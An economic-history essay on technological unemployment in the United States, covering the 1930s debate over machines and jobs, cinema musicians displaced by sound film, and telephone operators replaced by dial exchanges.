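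Vanek's steady total is less conclusive than it looks because it covers only full-time housewives, and that group changed. In the 1920s it included nearly all married women. By the 1960s many married women had jobs and did only about 26 hours of housework a week, while those who stayed at home were more likely to have small children and the most housework. The economist Valerie Ramey combined time-use surveys for the whole century and estimated in 2009 that housework by all women of working age fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965. Cowan was therefore right that appliances brought no dramatic saving before 1940, but hours did fall somewhat when employed women are counted too.

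According to Damron's summary, Vidart argues in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* (2024) that electrification drew educated women into jobs by raising the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. This explanation does not depend on the washing machine. Gray's finding that demand for clerical and numerical skills rose in factories is consistent with it, since many of the new office workers were women. According to Gaggl and colleagues, a 2020 version of Vidart's study attributed about a third of the growth in women's participation in paid work between 1880 and 1960 to electricity.

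Vidart and Cowan can both be right, because a woman might take an office job that paid better than before and still do most of the housework, even with the new machines. Electricity did not quickly send large numbers of women out to work. About 22 per cent of American women were in the labour force in 1910, and the share was only two or three points higher by 1940, when most homes had electricity. Many employers still refused to hire married women or dismissed women when they married.

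## Machines and mass unemployment: the debate of the 1930s and the theatre musicians

Some workers in the concrete industry lost their jobs during the Depression because electricity became cheaper, and many Americans believed that machines had caused unemployment across the whole country. They had begun to say so while business was still good. On 26 February 1928 the New York Times ran the headline "March of the machine makes idle hands", according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*. The reporter, Evan Clark, thought that Americans could now make more than they could consume.

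The American Federation of Labor, the main alliance of trade unions, used census figures to make the case in *Unemployment in the United States*. Between 1899 and 1909 factory output grew by 59 per cent and factories employed 40 per cent more workers. Between 1919 and 1929 output grew by 42 per cent, but factories employed 585,000 fewer people. The Federation added these lost jobs to the five and a half million people who had joined the workforce since 1919 and concluded that the country needed more than six million new jobs. It thought garages, hotels, barber shops and the professions had supplied far too few. However, later estimates put unemployment in 1929 at about 3 per cent, so most of those people must have found work.

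### Lubin's laid-off workers

Finding new work could still take a long time. In 1928 Isador Lubin, an economist at the Institute of Economics in Washington, studied 754 people whom factories in Baltimore, Chicago and Worcester had laid off. According to the Federation's summary of his results, only 11.5 per cent of those who found new jobs did so within a month. More than 60 per cent were out of work for over three months, and 32 per cent for six months or more. Fewer than a third found any temporary work in the meantime, so most lived on their savings.

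Of the men who found work, nearly half took lower pay and 54 per cent changed trade. Clothing cutters became petrol station attendants and warehouse watchmen, and a skilled lathe operator took a job running a mixer in a cement-brick plant. Only 15 per cent of the group got jobs in the newer service industries that were supposed to absorb them, and few of the men over 45 found work.

The Federation was using the study to argue for its own programme, and Lubin had no comparison group of workers who had lost their jobs for other reasons and might have struggled too. But his results are hard to dismiss because 1928 was a prosperous year. If workers had trouble even then, they were not finding new jobs as quickly as many economists assumed.

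### Keynes and the Technocrats

John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He thought it was temporary and blamed Britain's trouble on "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes" (quoted by Mokyr and colleagues). He had written the essay as lectures in 1928, and he remained optimistic when he revised it after the slump began.

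Keynes expected that by 2030 people in the richer countries would live four to eight times as well as in 1930 and would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Income per head in Britain and the United States is already well within that range. But the average worker in both countries still works more than thirty hours a week, because people have mostly used higher productivity to buy more.

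Howard Scott, who led a movement called Technocracy, was much gloomier about the existing economy. In 1932 he and a group of engineers at Columbia University were charting how much energy and labour American industries used. They concluded that a system based on prices could not distribute what machines now produced and would collapse, though it survived. They wanted engineers to run the economy instead, and said adults between 25 and 45 would then need to work only 660 hours a year, or about sixteen hours a week for forty-one weeks. Newspapers covered the idea heavily that winter. Columbia ended its connection with Scott in January 1933, after critics found errors in his figures and doubtful claims about his training.

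### Limits on machinery

The government did briefly restrict machines. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, each industry wrote a code of fair competition, which the National Recovery Administration (NRA) oversaw. Most of the 500-odd codes set maximum hours and minimum wages. A few dozen also limited new equipment or the hours that existing equipment could run. The cotton textile code limited mills' machinery to two 40-hour shifts a week, and owners soon needed permission to add spindles or looms, except to replace old ones.

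The mill owners had wanted these limits more than the weavers had, because too many mills were running through the night and driving down the price of cloth. A rule against new looms protected firms that already had looms, but it did nothing about the stretch-out, so textile workers went on strike in 1934 while the code was still in force. The Supreme Court struck down the whole system in May 1935. Two years was too short to show whether the limits on machinery had saved any jobs, especially as the codes had changed hours and wages at the same time.

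In 1936 the labour committee of the House of Representatives called labour-saving devices "the chief cause of the growing number of unemployed", as Morin quotes it. By the usual estimates, however, unemployment had fallen from about 25 per cent in 1933 to about 17 per cent in 1936. The rate was still terrible, but machines had kept improving while it fell, which weakens the committee's explanation.

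Many people wanted to tax the machines. Woirol (2018), in *The Machine Taxers*, traces the idea from conversations among friends and letters to local newspapers to federal proposals. The idea had wide popular appeal but almost no support from professional economists. The tax historian Joseph Thorndike, quoted on TaxProf Blog (*Thorndike*, 2026), calls it a forgotten precursor of current proposals to tax AI.

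In 1940, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming proposed the most prominent bill. According to *Men and Machines*, a newspaper report of that year, the government would have taxed each firm's gross income minus what it paid for wages and materials. Suppose two firms each earn $100,000 and spend $50,000 on materials. One pays $40,000 in wages and would owe tax on $10,000. The other uses more machines, pays $15,000 in wages and would owe tax on $35,000. The bill would also have rewarded firms that used more labour than average.

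The formula had an obvious flaw. The money left after wages and materials also includes rent, interest and profit, so a firm with few machines would also have paid more in a good year. Time reported that Edsel Ford, president of the Ford Motor Company, raised a more basic objection before O'Mahoney's committee, saying that three million men made, sold and serviced cars because machinery had made production on that scale possible. The Marxist writer Lewis Corey had made the opposite argument in 1934 by counting only jobs at the Ford company itself, which after a refit in 1922 turned out more work with 40,000 workers than it had with 57,000.

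### What the economists disagreed about

Economists who doubted that machines caused lasting unemployment argued that the money saved on wages would create work elsewhere. If a shoe factory saves $10,000 in wages, it either cuts its prices, which leaves customers with $10,000 to spend on something else, or keeps the money, which its owners can spend or invest. Most economists of the late 1920s accepted a version of this argument, and Paul Douglas and Aaron Director revived it in 1931.

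After 1933 many economists emphasized prices and wages. They held that everyone would find work if prices and wages were free to adjust, and that rigid prices and wages kept people unemployed. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that "our present unemployment has little to do with machines" and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs.

Other economists saw nothing that would make the new jobs appear automatically. Owners might save the $10,000 instead of spending it, and customers might spend it on goods that took little labour to make. Ewan Clague, who later became Commissioner of Labor Statistics, argued in 1935 that industry would go on displacing workers faster than it took them back. In time, he added, "the surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death." Hans Neisser argued in 1942 that the theory supporting the optimists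 was weaker than they thought, but a first look at the evidence persuaded him that the public vastly exaggerated how much unemployment machines caused. EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014) reprints long extracts from his article.

Neisser also explained that unemployment figures could not decide the matter because too many other things affected them. Using them to refute the theory, he wrote, was like denying gravity because hardly anybody falls to the centre of the earth. Clague had already pointed out in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report on Employment Statistics* (1931) that an employer who installs a machine in a boom may keep the workers he no longer needs, then dismiss them when business slackens. Their unemployment looks like the result of the slump, even though the machine made them surplus. Clague thought it would be "foolhardy" to try to separate the two causes during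 a depression.

Separating them would have required records that hardly existed, such as output per hour for each industry and what later happened to people who lost their jobs to a particular machine. The committee that commissioned Clague's memorandum asked for an extra $200,000 to start collecting these records. Researchers would also have needed a comparison like Morin's of concrete plants, made about eighty years later.

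Better records would not have settled the whole debate, because people meant different things by "technological unemployment". Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, examined 153 articles in leading economics journals and found that most definitions were short and imprecise. Some writers counted job losses in one occupation, while others counted only a rise in unemployment across the whole economy. Clague and Lonigan could therefore have agreed on what happened to every worker in Lubin's survey and still disagreed about whether it was technological unemployment.

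### Field on productivity in the 1930s

In a 2003 article, the economic historian Alexander Field called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century, which would have surprised both sides of the debate. By his measure, the amount that the private economy outside farming produced from a given amount of labour and equipment grew by about 2.3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0 per cent in the 1920s and 1.9 per cent in the long boom from 1948 to 1973. In 1941 Americans produced at least a third more than in 1929 with about the same hours of work and the same stock of private equipment. Factories, electricity companies, shops, and lorries running on newly paved roads all contributed to the gain.

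So the people who said that industry needed fewer and fewer workers had noticed a real trend, but that trend cannot explain the slump. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. If machines had caused the job losses, output should have held up while jobs disappeared. Instead, both collapsed together, which points to a lack of spending.

Machines probably mattered more to the slow recovery. Fledderus and Van Kleeck noted that employment lagged behind production from 1933 to 1937, and that people talked more and more about technological unemployment. By 1937 output was slightly above its 1929 level, but about 14 per cent of workers still had no job. At Field's rate of productivity growth, industry could produce the same amount after eight years with about 17 per cent less labour and equipment. Shorter working weeks absorbed some of this, but output still had to grow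 well past its 1929 level before everyone could have a job again. Lonigan was right that a faster recovery in spending would have solved the problem, but Clague was right that the recovery would have to be a good deal larger because of the machines.

### How the war ended the argument

The recovery in spending came from the war. Unemployment fell from about 15 per cent in 1940 to just over 1 per cent in 1944, as the government bought huge quantities of weapons and the armed forces took in more than eleven million people. Managers who had been accused of creating too few jobs were now short of workers, and labour-saving machines helped the war effort. According to Econlib's summary of Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate, people largely dropped the issue after 1940.

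The war disproved the strongest claim, that machines had made millions of Americans permanently unnecessary. Employers took them back within four years, even though machines had improved by then. The war did not settle the harder question of whether a peacetime economy would employ everyone unaided, because nobody had doubted that a government could do so by spending without limit. The economists who kept working on the theory in the 1940s mostly concluded that nothing guaranteed it would. According to the historian Gregory Woirol, whom EconoSpeak also quotes, other economists had regained the confidence of the late 1920s by the early 1950s. Full employment had removed the reason to worry, and Keynesian policy seemed to offer a way to maintain it.

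### Insurance, hours and high schools

The Federation had ended its account of Lubin's workers with four demands: shorter hours, higher wages, federal employment offices, and guidance for people whose trades had disappeared. Congress created a national network of employment offices in 1933, and two larger measures followed.

The Social Security Act of 1935 led every state to set up unemployment insurance, and most began paying benefits in 1938. A worker typically received half of his former wage, up to about $15 a week, for at most about sixteen weeks. He qualified whether a machine or a slump had cost him the job, so officials did not have to settle the economists' argument before paying him. The third of re-employed workers in Lubin's figures who had been out for six months or more would have run out of benefits well before they found a job. Insurance also did not make up the lost wages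 of workers who took lower-paid jobs, such as a cutter who now pumped petrol. The laws left out farm workers and domestic servants.

Unions had hoped that shorter hours would spread the work among more people. The Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week in 1933, but it never became law. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 instead made employers in the industries it covered pay time and a half for work beyond 44 hours a week, and beyond 40 from October 1940. By then factories were already averaging fewer than 40 hours because they had so few orders, and the limit created few jobs at first. It mattered more after the war, when it stopped the working week from returning to its old length.

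High schools did the most to help the next generation. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have shown that the share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 9 per cent in 1910 to about half in 1940. Towns had begun building the schools long before the Depression, but more teenagers stayed in class during it because they had lost the chance of a job. Graduates could take the clerical and technical jobs that electrified factories were adding. A laid-off man of 50 benefited only if his children stayed at school, and the Federation reported that such families often had to send their children out to work.

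### The cinema orchestras

Cinema musicians were one group of workers who clearly lost their jobs to a machine. Silent films needed live music, and by 1926 about 22,000 musicians played in American cinemas, a fifth of the membership of the American Federation of Musicians, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), published by the union's New York branch. In August 1927 the country had 140 sound projectors. Warner Brothers released *The Jazz Singer* that October, and cinemas rushed to install sound. By January 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas had the equipment.

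Sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, and a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year, so an owner who replaced the orchestra could recover the expense in under four months. A small cinema that employed one pianist at $40 a week would have needed more than four years. Small cinemas had to convert anyway because audiences wanted sound films, and some in Washington that could not afford the equipment closed.

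The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) used union accounts to count job losses among theatre musicians. Every working member paid 2 per cent of his income into a defence fund, and the number of theatre musicians paying fell from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 in 1930–31. The large picture palaces still had orchestras of 50 to 75 for their stage shows, while ordinary cinemas dismissed all their musicians. The Depression and the decline of variety theatre must account for some of the fall, though cinema attendance was rising until 1930.

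Cinema companies told the Bureau that sound had created more jobs for projectionists than it had destroyed for musicians, since each sound projector needed two licensed operators where one man and a boy had done the work before. The Bureau's other figures are evidence against this. The union that included projectionists grew by about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931, fewer than the number of musicians who had lost their jobs. Washington's white cinemas had 103 operators and assistants before sound and 107 afterwards. The 34 assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40, but none of the new operators had been orchestra musicians.

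### What happened to Washington's musicians

The Bureau of Labor Statistics then traced individual musicians in Washington, which it chose because the Depression had hurt the city less than others of its size. An agreement in October 1930 let the cinemas dismiss most of their players at once. White cinemas cut 60 per cent of their musicians and Black cinemas cut 21 out of 23. The Bureau followed up 101 musicians about a year later, but all of them were white, so its findings don't show what became of the Black musicians.

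| Situation about a year later | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Not traced | 8 |

The Bureau's investigator visited about 50 of the dismissed musicians at home. One man, who had been studying law while he played, began practising a week after his dismissal and was happier for it. An organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher in the same cinema for $10, plus $15 for writing its advertisements. A widow with two children went from $42.50 a week as an organist to $16 in a department store. A man who had played with the singer Chaliapin in the Tsar's opera in Petrograd put $5,000 into a music shop that was failing. The investigator found only two or three families in desperate need, but most of the musicians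 wanted their old work back, and few had adjusted.

Radio gave some of the displaced musicians a little work. One Washington station paid local musicians about $8,000 in 1930 and $35,000 in the first eight months of 1931. The union's president thought that 500 or 600 people nationwide made a living from broadcasting, perhaps one for every 17 who had lost a cinema job. Songwriters did best. *The Birth of the Talkies* describes studios hiring them by the dozen, and George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract at the end of 1929.

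### The union's campaign

The musicians fought back early. In 1927 strikers in St Louis won seven weeks' full pay for orchestras that did not play because the films already had sound. Elsewhere, owners paid players to perform for ninety seconds between shows. *Labor Troubles* notes that these payments cost the cinemas very little compared with what they saved by dismissing everyone else. Strikes in Chicago, Seattle and other cities in 1928 did not stop the layoffs. In May 1929 the San Francisco branch sued unsuccessfully to stop cinemas using sound unless they also employed musicians.

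The national union then spent its money on persuading the public. By the end of 1928 its defence fund held $1.5 million. According to Time's *Music*, the union ran an advertisement in about 600 newspapers in the autumn of 1929, showing a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. In 1930 it invited readers to join the Music Defense League by sending in a coupon. Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts the League's spending at over $500,000. The union reported that 1,785,229 people joined in sixty days, which Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) takes as a sign that people readily support an underdog when it costs them nothing.

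The coupons did not bring back the orchestras. People who signed them could still see sound films, and weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to a record 90 million in 1930. The New York branch tried again with pickets and a boycott in 1936, but the national union refused to support it, and its board called off the campaign in July 1937.

### The recording ban

James Petrillo, who became president of the union in 1940, tried to cut off the supply of new recordings instead. Radio stations and jukeboxes were now using records in place of live bands, and only musicians could make the records. From 1 August 1942 he forbade union members to record for the commercial companies. They could still play on the radio, in films and in concerts.

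The companies had stockpiled recordings, and they filled the gap with singers, who did not belong to the union and could record with choirs behind them. Decca settled in September 1943, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. By then the War Labor Board had ordered the musicians back to work and President Roosevelt had personally asked Petrillo to give way, but Roosevelt's request did not end the dispute (Leiter, 1953, *The Musicians and Petrillo*).

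The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on every record sold, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on the most expensive. The money went into a fund that paid musicians to give free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. A 1947 law barred unions from running such funds on their own, and an independent trustee took over after a second recording ban in 1948. The union's victory was unusual because the owners of a machine paid something to the occupation it had harmed. But it came about fifteen years after cinemas dismissed their orchestras, when a musician who had lost his job at 56 in 1930 was over 70. The fund paid musicians who were playing in the 1940s, whether or not they had lost cinema work.

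### Did music suffer?

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the bandleader John Philip Sousa had warned of a different harm, that phonographs and player pianos would bring "a marked deterioration in American music and musical taste". He expected children to stop practising if a machine could play for them, and amateurs to disappear until only professionals and machines were left. As a composer he also had money at stake, and he complained that the makers of records and piano rolls paid composers nothing.

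Congress addressed the complaint about payment in the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers two cents for each copy of a song on a roll or record. This harm had already happened when Sousa wrote, and the law reduced it.

Sousa's forecast about amateurs came partly true. American factories made about 364,000 pianos in 1909, fewer than 50,000 a year at the bottom of the Depression, and about 200,000 in 1960. The population had doubled since 1909, so the 1960 figure was little more than a quarter as many per person. The phonograph was only one of several causes, since the car and the radio competed for the same money and evenings, and many of the pianos made in 1909 were player pianos. Schools, however, took up instrumental music on a scale Sousa had not foreseen, and he spent some of his last years conducting and judging their bands. Some young people learned from records. Bix Beiderbecke,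 one of the first great jazz cornetists, taught himself in Iowa by playing along with them.

Petrillo's union sometimes did more than the phonograph to keep amateur musicians from being heard. In 1942 he stopped NBC from broadcasting the student orchestra of the summer music camp at Interlochen, Michigan, because the students were not union members. Congress objected, and in 1946 it passed a law against the practice.

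No one can test whether musical taste declined, because people disagree about what good taste is. Sousa might have counted the spread of jazz as proof that he was right. The loss to towns is easier to identify. In a place with one cinema, its pianist or organist was often among the few people who made a living from music, and after 1930 that job had usually disappeared. Audiences heard better orchestras than before, but the performance was the same at every showing.

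Neither Sousa nor the union foresaw that deaf people would be the audience that lost most from sound films. Deaf people had followed silent films as easily as anyone else by reading the titles. Their clubs wrote to the studios asking them to keep making silent films, or at least to print the dialogue on the screen. Blind people, however, wrote to thank the studios for films they could at last enjoy.

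## The dial telephone and the operators it replaced, 1917 to 1978

The Bell telephone companies took almost sixty years to replace their local operators with dial equipment, one town at a time, whereas cinema owners dismissed most of their musicians within about three years. Because the change was so slow, economists can compare towns that had converted with similar towns that had not. They can therefore learn far more about the operators than the Bureau of Labor Statistics could about 101 musicians in Washington.

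### At the switchboard

An operator sat at a board with a socket for each subscriber's line. When a subscriber lifted the receiver, a small lamp lit up. The operator plugged a cord into that line, asked for the number, and plugged the other end into the line the caller wanted. An exchange, the building where the lines met, served up to about 10,000 subscribers.

In a large city, most calls went to a different exchange and needed at least two women. An "A" operator took the number and passed it to a "B" operator at the other exchange, who rang the subscriber there. The "A" operator also timed calls and wrote out the billing tickets. According to a 1940s government report cited in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), an "A" operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times, and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000, or about one every four seconds.

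AT&T wanted young women who had good hearing and legible handwriting and could stay calm with rude customers. Former operators described the work as exhausting but better paid and more interesting than a factory job. In 1920 about one in 25 young, white, American-born women with a job was a telephone operator. Up to 40 per cent of operators left every year, so many more women had worked as operators at some time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 per cent of white American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

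### Why growth made calls more expensive

Unlike most firms, a telephone company that relied on operators could not serve each customer more cheaply as it grew. Each new subscriber can call everyone already on the network, so a network of N subscribers has N(N−1)/2 possible connections. A hundred subscribers have 4,950, 10,000 have about 50 million, and 45,000 have just over a billion.

Feigenbaum and Gross therefore treat the cost of manual service as rising roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. This is a simplification, since nobody calls everyone in the city. The practical problem was that more calls needed more than one operator. In a town with one exchange, one operator could complete a call. If the town grew to ten exchanges of equal size, and people called all parts of it equally often, nine calls in ten would need a second operator. The company would need nearly twice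 as many operators for the same number of calls, and each would have to learn more exchange names and routes.

By 1930 people in the industry were warning that AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators if it kept growing at the same rate.

### How a dial call worked

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the first automatic switch in 1889. He supposedly did so because the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and sent Strowger's calls to her husband.

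In Strowger's system, later fitted with a dial, the caller sends the number as pulses of current. At the exchange, each pulse lifts a metal arm one step, so the four pulses sent by dialling a 4 raise it to the fourth row of contacts. The arm then sweeps along that row until it finds a free path to another switch, which does the same with the second digit. The last two digits move a final switch up and then across to one of a hundred lines. When the caller hangs up, the arms fall back into place.

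Callers in big cities had always asked for an exchange by name, such as "Main 1234", but they couldn't dial a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers. A caller who wanted Main 1234 dialled M, A and I, which shared holes with 6, 2 and 4, and then the four digits.

### Sixty years of conversion

Strowger offered his invention to the Bell System, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Bell's managers thought no machine could match the attention operators gave, and they disliked making customers do the dialling. Smaller independent companies bought the equipment instead, especially for rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard all night. AT&T ran its own trials in the early 1900s and found no worthwhile saving.

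In 1917 Bell's engineers began recommending dial equipment for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 per cent. They told Bell's local companies to keep manual service in smaller places. The first Bell dial exchange opened in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

Converting each place to dial took two or three years of preparation because the companies had designed everything else around the operator. They had to hand out new telephones, renumber subscribers, print new directories, find another way to record calls for billing, and sometimes put up a new building. The cutover, when engineers disconnected the switchboards and connected the dial equipment, took a few minutes.

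The savings also shrank quickly with the size of the town. In Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service by 1940. The figure was 79 per cent for the next 50 cities, 31 per cent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent for the rest. About a third of Bell telephones had dial service in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940. The Depression slowed the work, and a wartime shortage of copper stopped it. The last Bell exchange to convert, on 4 June 1978, was on Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 residents.

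AT&T was a regulated monopoly, but lack of competition may not explain its delay. Conversion was also slow in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. Regulation may have encouraged AT&T to convert, since a company could use the cost of new equipment to justify higher charges. Local newspapers often reported a rate increase after an exchange switched to dial, so subscribers frequently paid more while doing part of the operator's work themselves.

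### The Senate and the subscribers

The best-known objection came from the United States Senate, after the telephone company installed dial telephones in the Capitol. In May 1930 Carter Glass of Virginia proposed a resolution to have the company remove them from the Senate's offices within thirty days. In it, he complained that dial telephones were harder to use, that they did not speed up calls, and that senators now had to "perform the duties of telephone operators". The Senate passed the resolution without objection. TIME's *CONGRESS* (1930) listed it among the week's business.

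Clarence Dill of Washington said that dialling took two hands and good light, and that a caller who did not turn the dial far enough got a wrong number. He asked why the resolution did not ban dial telephones from the whole District of Columbia, and Glass said he hoped the company would take the hint. But some younger senators preferred the dial. The day before the company was due to remove the dial telephones, Millard Tydings of Maryland proposed to let each senator choose, but the dial's opponents blocked him. The company ended the quarrel by supplying telephones that worked with or without dialling. Glass accepted this "so long as I am not pestered with the dial".

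His resolution did not mention the operators' jobs. He was nearly right about speed, since Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a typical business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. He was also right that the dial moved work from paid operators to unpaid callers, and Bell's managers had disliked it for that reason thirty years earlier.

Other subscribers also resented having to dial. The companies taught them how through newspaper and radio announcements, short films in cinemas, and in-person demonstrations. They made allowances for people who refused, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to place their calls. Few subscribers seem to have refused for long, perhaps because most had no manual service to go back to once their exchange switched to dial.

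### The operators' unions

In April 1919 about 8,000 operators in New England went on strike, shut down most of the region's telephone service for six days, and won higher pay. A second strike there in 1923 failed. Both strikes were mainly about pay and working conditions, and neither aimed to stop the dial, which had barely arrived. In the early 1920s, company unions set up by management replaced the operators' own unions across the country, so most operators had no independent union when their exchanges switched to dial.

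A strong union does not seem to have protected operators from the dial. Cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were nearly nine percentage points more likely to have begun switching to dial by 1940 than otherwise similar cities. Companies may have been keener to replace organised workers, but the link disappears in some versions of the analysis, and a city's size mattered far more.

Newspapers regularly reported the jobs lost at each switch to dial service, and Congress eventually held hearings at which union representatives faced AT&T executives. Someone warned in 1940 that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years, but this took until 1978. The dial also weakened strikes, the operators' strongest form of pressure. When some 350,000 telephone workers struck in April 1947, people with dial telephones could still make local calls.

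### Tracing the cutovers and the women

AT&T let its regional companies make the decision to convert to dial service, so no one had a complete list of conversions. Feigenbaum and Gross found a 1937 document in AT&T's archives with dates for large cities, then read more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find the rest. Local papers nearly always announced the change, because readers needed to know when to start dialling. They identified 688 cities that had converted by the April 1940 census. Of the 2,922 cities they could follow through every census from 1910 to 1940, 332 had converted.

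Their main comparison uses 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually converted all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover. Similar cities could convert years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, but Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939. The two economists used difference-in-differences, comparing cities that had converted with cities of similar size that had not. Before the cutovers, employment, marriage and school attendance had been moving in much the same way in both groups.

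Individual operators were harder to trace from one census to the next, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. If a descendant had attached both a 1920 and a 1930 record to the same woman, the researchers could follow her even if her surname had changed.

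They traced about 27,000 operators to the following census in this way. Where possible, they compared each operator with working women of similar age from the same neighbourhood who had the same race and marital status. The method misses about five operators in six. It probably misses women without children more often, since they have no descendants to put them on a family tree, and some of those women may have been career operators. Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for known differences between the women they traced and those they did not, and they found that a cutover did not affect a woman's chance of being traced.

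### Young women who came later

The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a cutover to dial service, and the fall was permanent. The share of young white American-born women who had any job changed by only an estimated 0.03 percentage points, although the lost operator jobs amounted to about two-thirds of a point. Given the margin of error, a fall as large as the lost jobs is unlikely but not impossible. Young women also did not marry earlier or stay in school longer.

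They went into other work. The table shows, for each age group, the percentage-point change after a cutover in the share of working women who held each job.

| Job | Aged 16 to 20 | Aged 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.11 |

People who feared that the dial would leave girls without a first job were mostly wrong, but the youngest often started in worse jobs. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Feigenbaum and Gross say that working women aged 19 to 22 held jobs that paid about the same as before, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paid ones. Secretarial work paid about as well as the switchboard, but restaurant work paid less.

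### Why the jobs came back

Feigenbaum and Gross considered six reasons why employment might have held up.

| Possible reason | What they found |
|---|---|
| Employers hired more young women because wages fell | No clear fall in wages in the 1940 census |
| Would-be operators pushed other people out of their jobs | Young white women's share of the replacement occupations did not rise |
| Dial equipment created other telephone work | The technicians were nearly all men, and young women got no more of the other telephone jobs |
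| Cheaper or faster calls helped other businesses to grow | Charges usually rose, and callers saved very little time |
| Another technology arrived in the same towns at the same time | The numbers of electricians, car mechanics and lorry drivers did not change |
| Employers found new uses for young women's work | Typing and secretarial jobs grew in local industries that had never had them |

The last explanation matches what Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the extra secretarial jobs after a cutover appeared in local industries that had not employed a typist, stenographer or secretary up to 1900. A doctor who had never had a stenographer, for example, might now hire one to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in these years. Some employers may have wanted such workers before the cutover but been unable to compete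 with the telephone company for them.

The evidence for this is good but indirect, since it relies partly on ruling out other reasons. The check on wages was weak and could have missed a change of up to 10 per cent. Restaurants show no similar spread into new industries, so the explanation fits secretaries better than waitresses, who gained more of the jobs.

Employment also recovered less well in towns that depended heavily on manufacturing, where most jobs went to men and there were fewer offices that might have hired another typist. In the cities where the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after a cutover, and it fell more where the local slump was worse. Morin found the same pattern among concrete plants, so new uses for workers seem to depend on demand for what employers sell.

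### The women already at the switchboard

Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years after a census recorded them as operators, those whose city had switched to dial in the meantime were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be in the job than those in other cities. The switch reduced the number who stayed by about a third.

The effect grew with age. A cutover lowered the chance of still being an operator by 5 percentage points for women who had been 16 to 20, 7 points for those who had been 21 to 25, and 14 points for those over 25. The oldest group was also about 7 points less likely to have any job, so roughly half of those who lost their operator jobs seem to have stopped working. The effect on having any job was smaller and less certain for younger women.

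Operators who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less, on average, than the occupations of comparable operators elsewhere. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. By this measure, women in their early twenties did worse than women over 25, who were more likely to leave work altogether. The census did not record earnings until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the typical pay for each woman's occupation, which would miss pay cuts within the same occupation.

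Few displaced operators found work that used their experience. Only about one in a hundred moved to another job in a telephone company because of a cutover. The number running switchboards for hotels, hospitals or other firms did not reliably rise, although such jobs were becoming more common. Operators from cities that had switched to dial, especially those over 20, were somewhat more likely to have moved away.

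These effects would look larger if more women had stayed in paid work. Only 41 per cent of the women in the study, operators and neighbours together, had a job ten years later, whether or not their city had converted. Most of the operators who were no longer working would have left the switchboard anyway, so the loss fell on the minority who would have stayed.

### What the companies did for their staff

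The census shows where the women were after a decade but not what happened to them in between. To help fill that gap, the Women's Bureau, a federal agency, surveyed 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs to the dial telephone. Ethel Best reported the results in 1933, and Feigenbaum and Gross summarise them.

| Situation a year later | Women |
|---|---|
| Working for the telephone company again | 18 |
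| Shop work | 10 |
| Clerical work | 8 |
| Running a switchboard for another employer | 7 |
| Factory work | 4 |
| Other work, such as waitressing, nursing or hairdressing | 4 |
| None of these | 27 |

About two-thirds of the 78 women had a job, compared with about half of Washington's musicians. Many of the women who found work had been unemployed for a while and then earned less than before. But the group was small and came from only two cities, and the Women's Bureau had no similar women in cities that had not converted to dial to compare them with.

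Some of the 18 had transferred to exchanges in other cities. The companies also asked local businesses to find work for the rest, because there were enough dismissals to attract public attention. A transfer to another town would have been little help to a woman with a husband or parents to look after.

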